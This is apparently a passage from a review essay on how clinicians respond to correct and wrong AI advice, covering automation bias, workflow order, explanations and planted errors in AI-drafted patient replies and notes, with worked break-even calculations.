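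Kücking and colleagues are more guarded than Liu and colleagues about how AI-assisted work compares with unaided work. They write that incorrect advice reduced accuracy and that the overall effect of introducing AI was equivocal, as the gains from correct advice and the losses from incorrect advice counteracted each other.

In an earlier analysis by the same group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues), 210 German physicians and nurses did the same task between November 2023 and January 2024. Quite possibly, many of them were the same people. They judged six photographs unaided and then six with recommendations, half of which were wrong. The researchers had told them to expect recommendations, but not that any could be incorrect. On average, participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations.

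The 39% figure overstates over-reliance because the question has a yes-or-no answer. A clinician who ignored the software and was right 70% of the time would still agree with 30% of the wrong recommendations through her own mistakes. Over-reliance is better measured by how far agreement rises above the level expected from such mistakes.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is older, but it has the clearest figures on the effect of experience. Its 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious an image looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed AI, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

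| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. With correct suggestions (first column), the three groups were within three points of each other. A hospital that assessed its readers only while the software was working well would therefore see almost no difference between beginners and veterans, and would not learn how much worse the beginners do when the software is wrong.

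The same column shows some under-reliance. Even when the right category was on the screen, readers at every level chose a different one for roughly a fifth of the images.

Yu and colleagues found the same levelling in blood diseases. Before seeing the model's list, haematologists did significantly better than physicians who had just finished residency and than attending doctors from other specialties. Afterwards, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The less specialised doctors had improved, while the haematologists had not improved significantly.

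In the wound studies, specific skill seems to matter more than general seniority. Clinicians with certified wound-care training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. Age made no difference. In the later analysis, longer work experience and better unaided performance were associated with higher accuracy, but both mattered far less than whether the advice was correct. Physicians resisted wrong advice better than nurses in the earlier analysis, after adjustment for other factors, but the later one found no significant effect of profession on accuracy.

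Computers interpreted electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, long before chatbots suggested diagnoses. In a 2018 study by Bond and colleagues, cited in the earlier wound paper, both experts and non-experts were significantly less accurate when the computer proposed a wrong diagnosis, though experts were less susceptible. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, mentions a study of how such errors affected patient care. Clinicians accepted incorrect computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

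Experience limits the harm from wrong advice but doesn't prevent it, since even a very experienced radiologist's accuracy can fall by 37 percentage points. Less experienced clinicians stand to lose more from wrong advice and gain more from correct advice, so whether the advice helps them overall depends on how often it is wrong.

### How often can the advice be wrong?

A little algebra gives the break-even point. Let *b* be a clinician's accuracy without assistance, *c* the accuracy with correct advice, and *w* the accuracy with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases, average accuracy with assistance is

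(1 − *e*) × *c* + *e* × *w*.

Assistance helps on average as long as this is higher than *b*. Rearranging, it helps while

*e* < (*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *w*).

The fraction divides the gain in performance from correct advice, compared with unaided work, by the difference in performance between correct and wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues measured this difference.

In an invented example, a clinician's accuracy is 75% unaided, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Correct advice adds 15 points and wrong advice removes 20, so the break-even error rate is 15/35, or 43%. Assisted accuracy is 86.5% if one suggestion in ten is wrong, but falls to 72.5%, below the unaided rate, if half are wrong.

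The 43% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that correct advice adds 15 points. If it adds only 3, because the clinician was nearly as good without it, the threshold falls to 3/23, or 13%. These lower figures may be closer to the truth for some language models. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, though the confidence interval runs from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

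We can combine the values of *c* and *w* from the experiments with a range of guesses for *b*. In the table below, we use the main score for the Pakistani trial and assume a loss of 28 points on each case with an error, which gives a *w* of about 57%.

| Assumed score without AI | Break-even, Pakistani physicians | Break-even, inexperienced radiologists | Break-even, very experienced radiologists |
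|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 33% | 61% |
| 70% | 53% | 16% | 33% |
| 75% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| 80% | 18% | Never helps | 6% |

Unaided accuracy (*b*) has the largest effect here. For the very experienced radiologists, raising *b* from 70% to 80% lowers the system's tolerable error rate from a third of cases to 6%. A trial without an unaided group therefore omits the most important number for deciding whether to use the software.

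The columns for radiologists also shouldn't be compared directly, since beginners and veterans presumably start from different accuracy levels. A beginner who gets 60% right alone breaks even at 33%, while a veteran who gets 75% right alone breaks even at 20%. The veteran's break-even point is lower, even though she is much better at resisting bad suggestions, because she has less to gain from good ones.

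The wound study offers a rough check from real data. If half the recommendations were wrong, as in the earlier analysis, an equivocal overall effect would put the break-even error rate for that task around 50%. But an equivocal result is imprecise, so the rate could be well above or below that, and results for yes-or-no judgements about photographs are a poor guide to differential diagnosis.

The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, although sending a man with angina home does more harm than ordering a needless heart tracing. In the invented figures, correct advice gains 15 points and wrong advice loses 20 compared with working alone. If the mistakes that wrong advice causes are three times as serious as those that correct advice prevents, the loss counts as 60, and the break-even rate drops from 43% to 20%.

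A more technical problem is that the formula probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. It assumes that clinicians would do equally well unaided on the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong, but a model's errors probably cluster in hard cases, where clinicians struggle too. Yu and colleagues saw signs of this. The models were more likely to list the patient's disease, and ranked it higher, when the admitting physicians' original diagnosis was better. If clinicians would get only 60% of the model's failures right unaided, and wrong advice leaves them at 55%, the advice has lowered their accuracy by 5 points, not the 20 that the simple formula gives. Researchers who plant errors in ordinary cases may be choosing cases that clinicians would otherwise have got right.

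*w* can also change as models improve. Newer models than ChatGPT-4o should give wrong advice less often, which lowers *e*. But clinicians who have seen a system be right for months may check it less, so each remaining error would do more harm and *w* would fall. The mammography experiment created a very short version of this experience by starting with ten correct suggestions. In the invented example, if *w* fell from 55% to 30%, the break-even rate would fall from 43% to 25%.

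### From trial to clinic

Errors were common in all of these experiments. Half the recommendations were wrong in the earlier wound study and for the Pakistani physicians in the flawed-advice group, and 30% were wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment. The average losses therefore don't apply to a clinic where errors are rarer. If each wrong suggestion causes a loss of 28 points and one in twenty is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points, but all of it falls on the one patient in twenty whose suggestion is wrong.

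The loss per error could be smaller or larger in a trial than in a clinic. A physician who sees three faulty recommendations in little more than an hour may well become suspicious, and the later errors would then do less harm than they would in a clinic, where the previous hundred suggestions were fine. But participants in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, so they may accept advice they would question when treating a real patient.

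The cases were also short and complete. The Pakistani physicians had about twelve minutes per vignette, with the facts already written down. A doctor seeing the man with chest pain has to decide whether to ask about stairs. Unlike a vignette, practice may also give her a second chance to make the diagnosis, if the heart tracing comes back abnormal or the man returns the following week. Time pressure probably causes more errors. In an editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, Khera and co-authors expected the usual pressures on clinicians to compound errors from automation bias.

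Random assignment in these trials shows that the wrong advice caused the lower scores, but not why any particular physician followed it. Qazi and colleagues put "automation bias" in their title, and their physicians did follow wrong advice from a machine. However, anchoring, confirmation bias or a gap in knowledge could also lead to the same wrong answer, just as they could explain an error in a signed note.

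In one experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. The last section left open whether doctors trust software more or less than they trust a colleague, and this experiment suggests the difference may be small. If so, some of what these trials call automation bias is the ordinary difficulty of evaluating advice on a question one can't answer confidently oneself.

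Yu and colleagues recorded physicians' answers before they read the list, which makes it possible to distinguish a doctor who then abandoned a correct diagnosis from one who was wrong all along. The marking scheme in the Pakistani trial requires findings for and against each diagnosis, but it can't distinguish confirmation bias from copying the model's reasons, because either could produce a one-sided answer.

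## Experiments on when and how a suggestion is shown

A clinician may repeat wrong AI advice for several reasons, and researchers can narrow them down by changing when the advice appears. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the software's answer together with the case. In a clinician-first workflow, she commits to an answer before seeing the software's, and may then revise her own.

### What the order can reveal

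If the doctor sees the software's list for the man with chest pain first, with muscle strain at the top, it can anchor her before she has considered the case herself. If she has already written "angina", confirmation bias should lead her to discount the list because it conflicts with her answer. Both biases should make final answers closer to the software's when its list is shown first. Comparing the two orders can therefore show that order matters, but not which bias is responsible.

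It helps to look at suggestions that agree with the doctor as well as those that conflict. Suppose again that she puts the chance of muscular pain at 60%, and that the software is accurate enough for its suggestion to multiply or divide her odds by four. (The numbers are invented.)

| How the doctor treats the suggestion | Chance of muscular pain if the software agrees | Chance if the software disagrees |
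|---|---|---|
| Gives it full weight | 86% | 27% |
| Anchors on her own 60% and gives it half weight | 75% | 43% |
| Gives it half weight only when it conflicts (confirmation bias) | 86% | 43% |
| Distrusts the software and thinks it deserves half weight | 75% | 43% |

The last three doctors all end up at 43% when the software disagrees, so researchers can detect confirmation bias only when it agrees. To distinguish distrust of the software from anchoring on the doctor's own answer, they could show her the suggestion before she answers. Distrust would still make her give the suggestion less weight, but she couldn't anchor on an answer she hadn't given yet.

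Many studies don't vary whether clinicians see a suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for example, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then reassessed them with a model's suggestions. Because every physician made a diagnosis first, the study can't measure the effect of doing so.

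### Veterinary radiologists and red triangles

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied when radiologists saw the AI's suggestions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The software gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the software's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers.

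When the software flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the clinician-first group 65%. That difference is weak evidence by itself (*p* = 0.07). A sharper comparison is between findings just below and just above the 60% confidence threshold, because findings at 58% and 62% should look much alike, but the software marks only those above the threshold with a triangle.

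In the clinician-first group, the share of findings reported rose from 25% just below the threshold to 40% just above it. These radiologists had settled nearly all their answers before they saw a triangle, so most of that 15-point rise must come from the images. In the AI-first group, the share rose 28 points, from 20% to 48%. The extra 13 points are a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect. The effect was much weaker for findings that needed urgent care. AI-first radiologists reported 67% of these findings when they were flagged, and clinician-first radiologists reported 65%.

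The clinician-first radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the software. This looks like confirmation bias, and it reduced their accuracy. After revision, their answers still differed from the software's on 11% of findings, and the software was more accurate overall (94% against 90%). Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one of the two was right in each disagreement. The four-point gap therefore means the software was right in about two thirds of them.

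Only 52% of the software's flags were correct, so radiologists had good reason to distrust a red triangle. The software missed real findings about as often as the radiologists did, but it was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms. Its useful advice was therefore mostly the absence of a triangle beside a finding the radiologist had reported. That absence is easy to overlook, and only 18 of the 70 revisions withdrew a finding in response to it. "Correct" here means the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed with one another about these images.

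On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the software's output first were more accurate when the software was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). If these differences are real, showing the output first improves overall accuracy as long as the software is wrong less than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, though, both differences could easily be due to chance.

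### AI as a first or second opinion

A trial with physicians comes closer to the chest pain case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) recruited 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. The doctors worked through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Twenty-seven saw its analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary resources, pasted them into the system with the vignette, and then revised or kept those answers. The system could also compare the doctor's analysis with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

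The AI-first group scored 85% and the clinician-first group 82%. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The team designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so the result doesn't rule out a modest effect of order. AI-first doctors scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. This finding came from one of several secondary comparisons and needs to be replicated.

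Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without AI. That baseline came from the clinician-first group's initial answers, so the group's 7-point improvement includes any gain from looking at the case again. A group that revised without AI would have shown how large that gain was.

Unlike the radiologists, these doctors often revised their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Writing an answer down evidently doesn't always make people cling to it. The difference may be due to the task. Everett and colleagues gave doctors a written argument about one case and made them choose whether to revise, while the radiologists got a confidence figure for each of 33 findings and could move on without making that choice.

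### When the second opinion copies the first

Another problem with the clinician-first workflow was that the model didn't reliably analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, as the researchers had told it to. In a sample of 29 clinician-first cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% of cases in which the model hadn't seen a doctor's answers.

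This makes the trial a poor test of confirmation bias. Doctors can discount contrary advice only if they receive it, and the clinician-first group probably received less. Doctors in the AI-first group may have done better on the final diagnosis partly because they got a more independent opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. In one condition, the model saw reasoning from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The models then listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while the most resistant version of Gemini 3 Pro had no drop. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost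 accuracy in the three models where they tried it.

Copying also makes agreement less informative. Suppose an independent model agrees with 80% of a doctor's correct diagnoses and 20% of her wrong ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by four, so if she was 60% confident, she should now be 86% confident. If showing the model her answer raises its agreement with her wrong diagnoses to 40%, the odds only double, and she should be 75% confident. A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will still be 86% confident. Her overconfidence would look like confirmation bias, even though she weighed the evidence properly and was wrong only in thinking the model's answer was independent of hers.

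Doctors may set up this situation themselves. German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically described forming their own ideas first, then checking them with a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." If trainees include their diagnosis in the question, it may sway the model's answer.

### An assistant that follows the consultation

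In a real consultation, a suggestion can also appear while the doctor is still asking questions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested software that transcribes the conversation, shows a changing list of possible diagnoses, and proposes questions and examinations. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the software.

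Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations in April and May 2025 with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers drew the consultations from 40 deliberately difficult cases and randomly chose whether the doctor would see an AI assistant's suggestions. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and three other family doctors marked them without knowing in which consultations the doctor had seen the suggestions.

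The doctor's three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The adjusted gain was 12.3 points (95% confidence interval, 2.7 to 22.6). For the doctor's first-choice diagnosis, the gain was 9.2 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Doctors in the unassisted condition couldn't look anything up, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

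The study's test for over-reliance is better than most because the assistant also ran in the background when the doctor couldn't see it. Cusacovich and colleagues could therefore count how often unassisted doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant. The wound study described earlier lacked this baseline. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion. For the top row, the calculation assumes that every suggestion the researchers didn't count as wrong was right.

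| Assistant's suggestion | Hidden from the doctor | Shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| Wrong | 40% (19 of 47) | 57% (29 of 51) |

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion agreed with it more often than doctors who didn't see it, but the evidence for over-reliance is inconclusive. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8 (*p* = 0.09). Showing a correct suggestion also raised agreement by about 17 points. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would mean the doctors weren't telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, and benefited only because more of the suggestions were correct than wrong.

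The doctors in the "hidden" column never saw the advice, so following it can't explain their 40%. Part of the reason is that the assistant's only information was what came up in the conversation. If a doctor asks the man about lifting boxes but never about stairs, her diagnosis and the software's suggestions will both be based on a history that points to muscle strain. The software would then repeat the effect of her confirmation bias. Its suggested questions might help, but the published comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the list.

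The assistant appeared to improve results by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and worsen them by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers judged difficulty by how well unassisted doctors had done, with an average of only three unassisted consultations per case. If those few doctors were unlucky, the case would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would look better by comparison. The reverse happens for easy cases.

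### Do explanations expose wrong advice?

An explanation gives the doctor something to check, so it might help her reject a wrong diagnosis, but it might also make that diagnosis more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning.

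Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on when radiologists accepted the advice only partly support this. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

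| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the list, but no more often than those who saw almost no explanation. The reasoning didn't make them more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, but there is little sign that it helped them catch errors. The earlier study of a biased model also found no significant benefit from explanations.

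Much of the accuracy gain may have come from GPT-4 being right more often. It gave one more correct answer in 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a single diagnosis, which alone could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, participants' accuracy was 90% with the single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant in these cases, but a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured it.

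The poor result for the list is more surprising, because doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. They cite older research by Fischhoff, where people shown a branching diagram of possible causes had trouble noticing what was missing. This can't be the full explanation, since the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong.

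Those seven cases are also the study's main weakness. GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step format and five in the single-diagnosis format, and the errors didn't all involve the same patients. The wrong answers in the list format may have been the most tempting. A better test would give every group the same wrong diagnosis and change only the explanation.

### Why good advice goes unused

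The best-known trial in this field seemed to show under-reliance, which gets less attention than over-reliance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a study run in late 2023, found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30), so physicians with access would have done better by copying its answers.

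Sánchez calls the trial by Goh and colleagues the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and concludes that assistance hasn't improved such reasoning. That conclusion is out of date because of a later trial by Everett and colleagues, which used the same vignettes and scoring system. Doctors without AI scored almost the same in both trials (a median of 74% and a mean of 75%), as did the model alone (medians of 92% and 89.5%). But doctors with AI scored 82% to 85% in the Everett trial, compared with 76% in the Goh trial. Cusacovich and colleagues also cite a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved performance on patient care tasks.

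Poor prompting could explain part of the change. Goh's physicians had an ordinary chatbot and had to work out how to use it, whereas Everett's pasted in the entire vignette and the researchers' instructions supplied the rest of the prompt. The model's score when used alone doesn't show what advice Goh's physicians saw. A physician who asked it one narrow question may never have received the good advice she is assumed to have ignored.

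Participants' inexperience with generative AI may also explain Goh's result. In Goh's trial, 32% of participants had never used it, compared with 8% in Everett's. The trials also differed in workflow, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. But doctors in the clinician-first group improved even after committing to a diagnosis. Poor prompting and inexperience explain Goh's result at least as plausibly as confirmation bias does.

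Prompting and the novelty of a chatbot can't explain the veterinary radiologists' behaviour. The software analysed the X-rays without prompts, and the researchers taught the radiologists to read its output and tested them on it. Many of its flags were false, so reasonable distrust explains some of their behaviour. But distrust doesn't easily explain why the weight they gave the software depended on whether they or the software went first, since both groups used the same software with the same error rate.

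Confirmation bias might explain why doctors reject advice that comes after they have reached an answer, but there are other possibilities. Reconsidering an answer takes effort, and being contradicted can be embarrassing. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, proposes that late advice threatens professional identity, especially for senior doctors whose standing rests on making their own decisions. A doctor who rejects advice for that reason may understand that the evidence is against her, whereas confirmation bias would mean that she misjudged it.

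Asking doctors to think aloud can help separate these explanations. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) used this method with 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians, who received both correct and incorrect advice from an AI system. The physicians often made wrong decisions when they failed to monitor their own reasoning properly while assessing the advice. This failure could lead a doctor to accept bad advice or dismiss good advice, so over-reliance and under-reliance may sometimes have the same cause.

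The strongest test of confirmation bias would compare how doctors respond when the AI agrees with them and when it disagrees, as in the first table. In Everett and colleagues' survey, 97% of the clinician-first group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. But the survey didn't separate cases where the AI agreed from cases where it didn't, and in about half of the sampled cases the AI's list had repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses.

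## Simulated review of drafted text with known errors

Doctors who review a draft, unlike those in the diagnosis experiments, start from a finished text, and whatever they leave unchanged goes to the patient or into the record. Researchers can plant errors in these drafts, as they did in diagnostic suggestions.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested replies to patients rather than notes. Many US health systems let patients write to their doctor through a secure website, and some use a language model to draft the answer. The details here come from two summaries, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, not from the article itself.

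Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI-drafted reply to each. They could edit a reply or send it as it was. Four drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

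Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. This last result adds little information beyond the miss rate, because even a reviewer who caught 80% of errors would miss at least one of four 59% of the time.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited something else and left the error in. An edited draft is therefore poor evidence that somebody checked its content.

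Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% trusted them and 95% found them helpful. At least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent one with an error in it. They may have been rating the whole set, most of which was sound, but their confidence clearly didn't depend on having caught the errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated checks of AI-drafted notes, compares the results by type of error. Its lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such checks. The paper reports that physicians caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is crude because there were only two errors of each type and 20 reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of 5 in 20 runs from about 11% to 47%.

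These omissions also differed from a missing fact in a note, which a physician catches by remembering the visit. Here the worrying symptoms were in the patient's message, which the physician had in front of her, and she needed medical judgement to notice that the draft did not treat them as urgent.

### What the miss rate can't explain

According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians missed errors because of automation bias, confirmation bias, fixation on the AI's answer when it looks plausible, and fatigue from overwork. They also suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

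All of these explanations are plausible, but the miss rate doesn't distinguish between them. Physicians in a hurry would also miss errors, as would physicians proofreading a colleague's letter. The misspelled drug name is the clearest example, since people overlook spelling mistakes in all kinds of text, including their own.

Neither summary describes a comparison group. The most useful one would be physicians who answered the same messages without a draft. Suppose 90% of them told the child's parents to seek urgent care. The draft would then have cut the share of safe replies from 90% to 25%. If only 30% of them did so, most physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, and the draft would have done little additional harm. (Both percentages for unaided physicians are invented.)

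That comparison would show whether the draft did damage, but to find out why, researchers would have to change one feature of the review at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Attribute the same drafts to a colleague | Automation bias: physicians should catch more errors when they think a person wrote the text |
| Record each physician's own assessment before showing the draft | Confirmation bias: errors that fit the physician's first view should be harder to catch |
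| Allow more time for each message | Haste: the catch rate should rise |
| Ask physicians only to look for errors | Ordinary proofreading failure: they should still miss many of them |
| Change the share of drafts that are faulty | Falling vigilance: the catch rate should fall as errors become rarer |

The first change could easily have little effect, as it did in the experiment on diagnostic advice that Sánchez cites. If so, "automation bias" would be a misleading name for much of what happened to these 20 physicians.

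### Edited replies stay close to the draft

In an earlier simulation, the reviewers didn't know who had written the drafts they edited. GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios about patients with cancer, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies, and later edited replies that GPT-4 had drafted. The US hospital group Mass General Brigham announced the results in 2024.

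The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the oncologists had written on their own. In *MEDEC*, a paper on finding errors in clinical text, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) take this similarity as a sign that doctors might adopt GPT-4's assessment.

Trust in machines can't fully explain the carry-over, because the oncologists believed in 31% of cases that a person had written GPT-4's draft. Anchoring on the first text they read would explain it at least as well. But keeping a good draft is also reasonable. The oncologists considered 58% of the drafts acceptable to send without edits, and they often kept GPT-4's educational material, presumably because they thought it would help the patient.

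The oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if left unedited, usually because GPT-4 had failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently. The similarity between the drafts and their edited versions doesn't show how many of these risks remained, because an oncologist could keep nearly all of a draft and still add a line telling the patient to go to hospital.

Later pilots in working clinics had different results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, reports that clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that the drafts could sometimes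 add editing work. Clinicians in a pilot can ignore a draft they dislike, so simulations that make them work through every draft may exaggerate how much drafted text ends up in the replies they send.

### Students who wrote their own notes first

The best available comparison of notes before and after exposure to an AI scribe's draft comes from medical students. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar et al., 2026) studied 104 first-year students at Yale who each examined an actor playing a patient during a practical exam in May 2025, then wrote a note on the encounter. A commercial scribe from Abridge then produced a separate note from each recording.

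Forty-seven students volunteered to write a second note. After submitting their own, they received the scribe's version and had 48 hours to write a "hybrid" note based on both. Trained fourth-year students scored ten elements of each note without knowing which notes were hybrids.

Most scores hardly changed. The average for the history of the present illness, for example, went from 87.5 to 87.8 out of 100, and the average for the assessment went from 79.3 to 78.7. The only notable change was in the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came. Its average fell from 69.1 to 59.6 (*p* = 0.05), and the number of students with an unacceptable entry rose from three to seven.

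Talwalkar and colleagues link this drop to missing symptom durations. Full marks for the chief complaint required the duration, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave it in that section. Some students seem to have shortened a complete entry to match the scribe's concise one. The authors treat this as a reminder of automation bias.

The evidence for that is weak because the researchers compared ten elements without correcting for multiple testing. Even if the AI notes had no effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result at this level about 40% of the time. Scores for the history also didn't fall, so the students may have kept the duration elsewhere in the note, with no information lost from the patient's record.

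The workflow probably explains much of the stability. In a clinic, the doctor starts from the AI draft and corrects it. These students had already gathered and organised the facts and written their own notes, so they were less likely to anchor on the AI note. They could also check it line by line against what they had written, whereas a doctor usually has only her memory. If they made no use of the AI note, they would resubmit their own text, whereas a doctor who makes no changes submits the AI's draft.

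The study therefore provides little evidence of how well people review a draft. A student could score well on the hybrid note without finding any faults in the AI version. About 55% of the students said the AI note left out important details, so many of them had read it critically. But the researchers planted no errors and didn't score the AI notes separately, so they couldn't calculate a catch rate.

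Most of the original notes were also good, which left little room for improvement. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest original scores improved, and eight of the 12 with the highest scores got worse. The AI note may have helped weaker writers and hurt stronger ones, but very low and very high scores also tend to move towards the average on a second attempt. No group revised its notes without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the AI note. Talwalkar and colleagues call for randomised trials that compare AI-first and human-first workflows.

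### Two doctors looking for errors

Reviewers do considerably better when their only task is to find errors. Ben Abacha and colleagues assembled 3,848 clinical texts to test whether language models can detect and correct medical errors, and had two doctors do the same task on 569 of the texts. Each text was either correct or contained one planted error, and about half of the test texts had one. Every error replaced a correct detail, such as a diagnosis, drug or next step, with a wrong one.

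The two doctors' best-known results are accuracies of 0.81 and 0.69, which Fox and colleagues also quote. Guessing would be right about half the time. The doctors' figures apply only to texts that the researchers adapted from medical exam questions. The other texts were real notes from hospitals in the University of Washington system, into which medical students had inserted errors.

| Judgement | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All texts |
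|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: whether there was an error | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| Doctor 2: whether there was an error | 69% | 77% | 72% |
| Doctor 1: which sentence was wrong, if any | 77% | 42% | 66% |
| Doctor 2: which sentence was wrong, if any | 65% | 71% | 67% |

In about a third of the hospital notes, Doctor 1 correctly said that there was an error but chose the wrong sentence. A clinician who did this in practice might change a correct statement and leave the error in the signed note.

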